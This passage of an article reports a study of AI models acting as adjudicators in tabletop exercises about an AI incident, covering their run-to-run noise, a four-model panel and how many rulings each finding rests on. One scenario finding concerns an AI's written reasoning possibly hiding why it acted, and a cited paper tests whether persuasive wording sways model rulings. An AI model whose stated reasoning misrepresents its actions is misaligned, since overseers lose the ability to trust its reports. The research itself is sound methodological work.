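| Opus 5, adjustable rules | 258 | 19 | −13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, adjustable rules | 279 | 18 | +8 |
| Opus 5, free judgement | 280 | 47 | +9 |
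| Gemini 3.1 Pro, free judgement | 251 | 44 | −20 |
| Panel of four | 279 | 40 | +8 |

The panel reversed the results of 40 moves, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. The success rate rose just from 72% to 74%, so an organiser who checked only that rate would probably have concluded that the panel and the rulebook were interchangeable.

Not all of these changes show a real difference between judgement and rules. Under free judgement, the model's own noise would account for a little over half of the changes from the rules. Epstein did not rerun the panel, so nobody knows how much of its 40 was noise.

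On one move, the panel's four models set targets of 14, 11, 17 and 12 and gave bonuses of 3, 3, 9 and 6, so their odds of success were 50%, 65%, 65% and 75%. They disagreed less than the targets alone suggest. Epstein first combined the panel's judgments by taking separate medians of the targets and the bonuses, which can pair a target with a bonus that no model gave together. He then switched to the median of the odds, which changed the panel's numbers on 307 of the 378 moves.

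Disagreements within the panel did not help show the organisers which rulings to check. When the four models were close together, their verdict differed from the rulebook's 9.1% of the time, and when they were far apart, 10.5% of the time. The models could also report that they were unsure, but none did so in 1,511 rulings. The lowest confidence any of them gave was 0.56, and only values below 0.4 counted as unsure.

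Human panels might do better. Jeremy Sepinsky of CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, argued at the 2022 forum that experts who debate and compromise can weigh likely outcomes much more robustly than dice alone. Epstein's panel does not test this, because his models never saw one another's views. But *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, from the US defence information centre CSIAC, warns that "open" adjudication, in which players argue out what their moves achieved, takes up the time of everyone in the room.

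### The finding that rests on 190 rulings and the one that rests on 15

Individual rulings matter to a reader only if they change the lessons of an exercise. The consultancy's four findings were that:

- the actors adopted a condition on releasing future agents
- the lab opened a part of the incident that it had kept in-house to outside investigators
- the investigators named a weakness they shared with the sceptics, that an AI's written reasoning may not show why it acted
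- the next generation of agents resumed its predecessors' work

Epstein identified the rulings that could affect each finding. The first two findings depend on whether a running score, to which many moves contribute, crosses a threshold. The other two depend on whether one particular move succeeds. After checking that his program could reproduce all nine original games from their logs, he recalculated the findings with each adjudicator's rulings. The table shows in how many of the nine games each finding occurred.

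| Finding | Rulings behind it, across nine games | Fixed rules | First runs of the six AI adjudicators | Reruns of four of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition adopted | 190 | 9 | 9 | 8 to 9 |
| Access granted | 76 | 3 | 2 to 3 | 2 to 3 |
| Successors resumed the work | 15 | 6 | 6 to 9 | 6 to 7 |
| Weakness named | 11 | 8 | 7 to 8 | 7 to 8 |

Every adjudicator's first run kept the condition on future agents in all nine games. The only exception among the reruns was one game with Gemini judging freely. The finding about the successors was much less consistent. It held in six games in the published exercise and in all nine under the panel, which would change "usually" to "always".

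Without the reruns, an analyst might also have concluded that the published count of the successor finding was too low, because every adjudicator that changed the finding in the first runs made it more common. When the same models ruled again, the count rose for one and fell for the other three, so the apparent pattern was at least partly noise.

Epstein hypothesizes from four findings that conclusions based on fewer rulings are easier to overturn. The table supports this only loosely. The finding with the fewest rulings, 11, never moved by more than one game, while the one with 15 moved by three, so the number of rulings is evidently not the only thing that matters.

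### What a reader of one run can count

Someone with the record of a single run can't measure how much results vary between runs, but can often count the rulings a conclusion depended on. The count gives an idea of how easily the same adjudicator, judging the same moves by the same players on another day, might have reversed the conclusion.

Suppose an adjudicator has a noise floor of 15%. A second reading would then have a 15% chance of reversing a conclusion that depends on one ruling. Now suppose the conclusion requires at least eight of 21 moves to succeed, where 21 is about the number of rulings behind the condition on future agents in each game. If 14 succeeded, a rerun would have to remove a net seven successes to reverse the conclusion. If each outcome is equally likely to change, that would happen less than once in a thousand reruns.

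However, the number of rulings that would have to change to reverse a conclusion matters as much as the number it rests on. If exactly eight of the 21 moves had succeeded, a rerun would reverse the conclusion about 22% of the time, more often than if it had rested on a single ruling.

The same question applies to exercises with human adjudicators. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising usually left the safety of the most advanced AI to a dice roll, so a good outcome often depended on that one result. The alliances between governments and companies in those games needed no ruling, because the players formed them directly with each other. RAND's Robot Insurgency sessions had no adjudicator, so errors in their findings can come from the players or the script but not from a ruling.

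Many rulings give less protection if they all rest on one belief. In the Vietnam games, umpires who thought that bombing could not break North Vietnam would have applied that view to every air raid. Twenty such rulings would be close to one ruling made twenty times, and a rerun with the same umpires would probably have produced the same result. League and Dawson describe this kind of belief as a thumb on the scale. Exposing it takes an adjudicator who doesn't share it, or evidence from outside the game.

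### Stable is not the same as right

Epstein's study contains no such evidence, because there is no correct answer to whether a regulator's demand would have succeeded in an imagined autumn. He acknowledges this limit. The panel disagreed with the rulebook on 40 moves, and people who trust either one can cite that figure as support.

Researchers can measure the accuracy of a model's rulings when a game's rules supply the answer. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026) uses a horror role-playing game whose rulebook settles whether an action needs a dice roll or simply succeeds. It presents the same action in neutral wording, with an appeal to authority, with false logic, or with something left out. If a model changes its ruling with the wording, that counts as an error. The same test would suit AI exercises, where a confident player might talk a facilitator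 into a generous ruling, but no rulebook settles questions such as how likely Beijing is to honour a treaty.

No people ruled on Epstein's 378 moves, so the study gives no noise floor for human adjudicators either. Human facilitators might be more consistent than the models because they remember the whole game, while the models saw only the scenario, the move, the player's resources and their own earlier rulings. But human facilitators might just as well be less consistent by the end of a four-hour session. Epstein's results also come from a single scenario, with much of the same text repeated in every game. The models' noise could be different in an exercise about Taiwan or a pandemic.

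Epstein was also testing his own project. His consultancy could profit if more people adopted these methods, as he discloses. He used Claude to write the analysis programs and draft the text, and Claude Opus 5 was one of the adjudicators under test. The rulings and programs are available on request, but the software that runs the exercise is not. The wargaming group that Downes-Martin chaired in 2017 recommended an independent review board to examine a game's adjudication as well as its design. Downes-Martin and colleagues also advised organisers to write down the rules for adjudication and to keep sponsors and others with a stake in the result from adjudicating. Epstein's fixed rules follow the advice on written rules, but nobody independent has yet reviewed the study.

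Epstein proposes that anyone who uses a model as a judge should publish a short statement including the method, the model and its settings, the noise floor and the number of rulings behind each conclusion. Most of this would take the organisers of an exercise very little effort. A facilitator could rule again on a few dozen written moves some months later, without seeing the first rulings, and report how many changed.

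Epstein plans to have two wargamers rule on 40 of the moves without seeing the models' decisions. If a wargamer and a model disagreed on six of the 40, the 95% interval for their disagreement rate would run from about 6% to 30%, too wide to show whether people differ from the model more than the model differs from itself. Having the wargamers rule on all 378 moves, twice, would answer that question and give the first human noise floor for an exercise of this kind.
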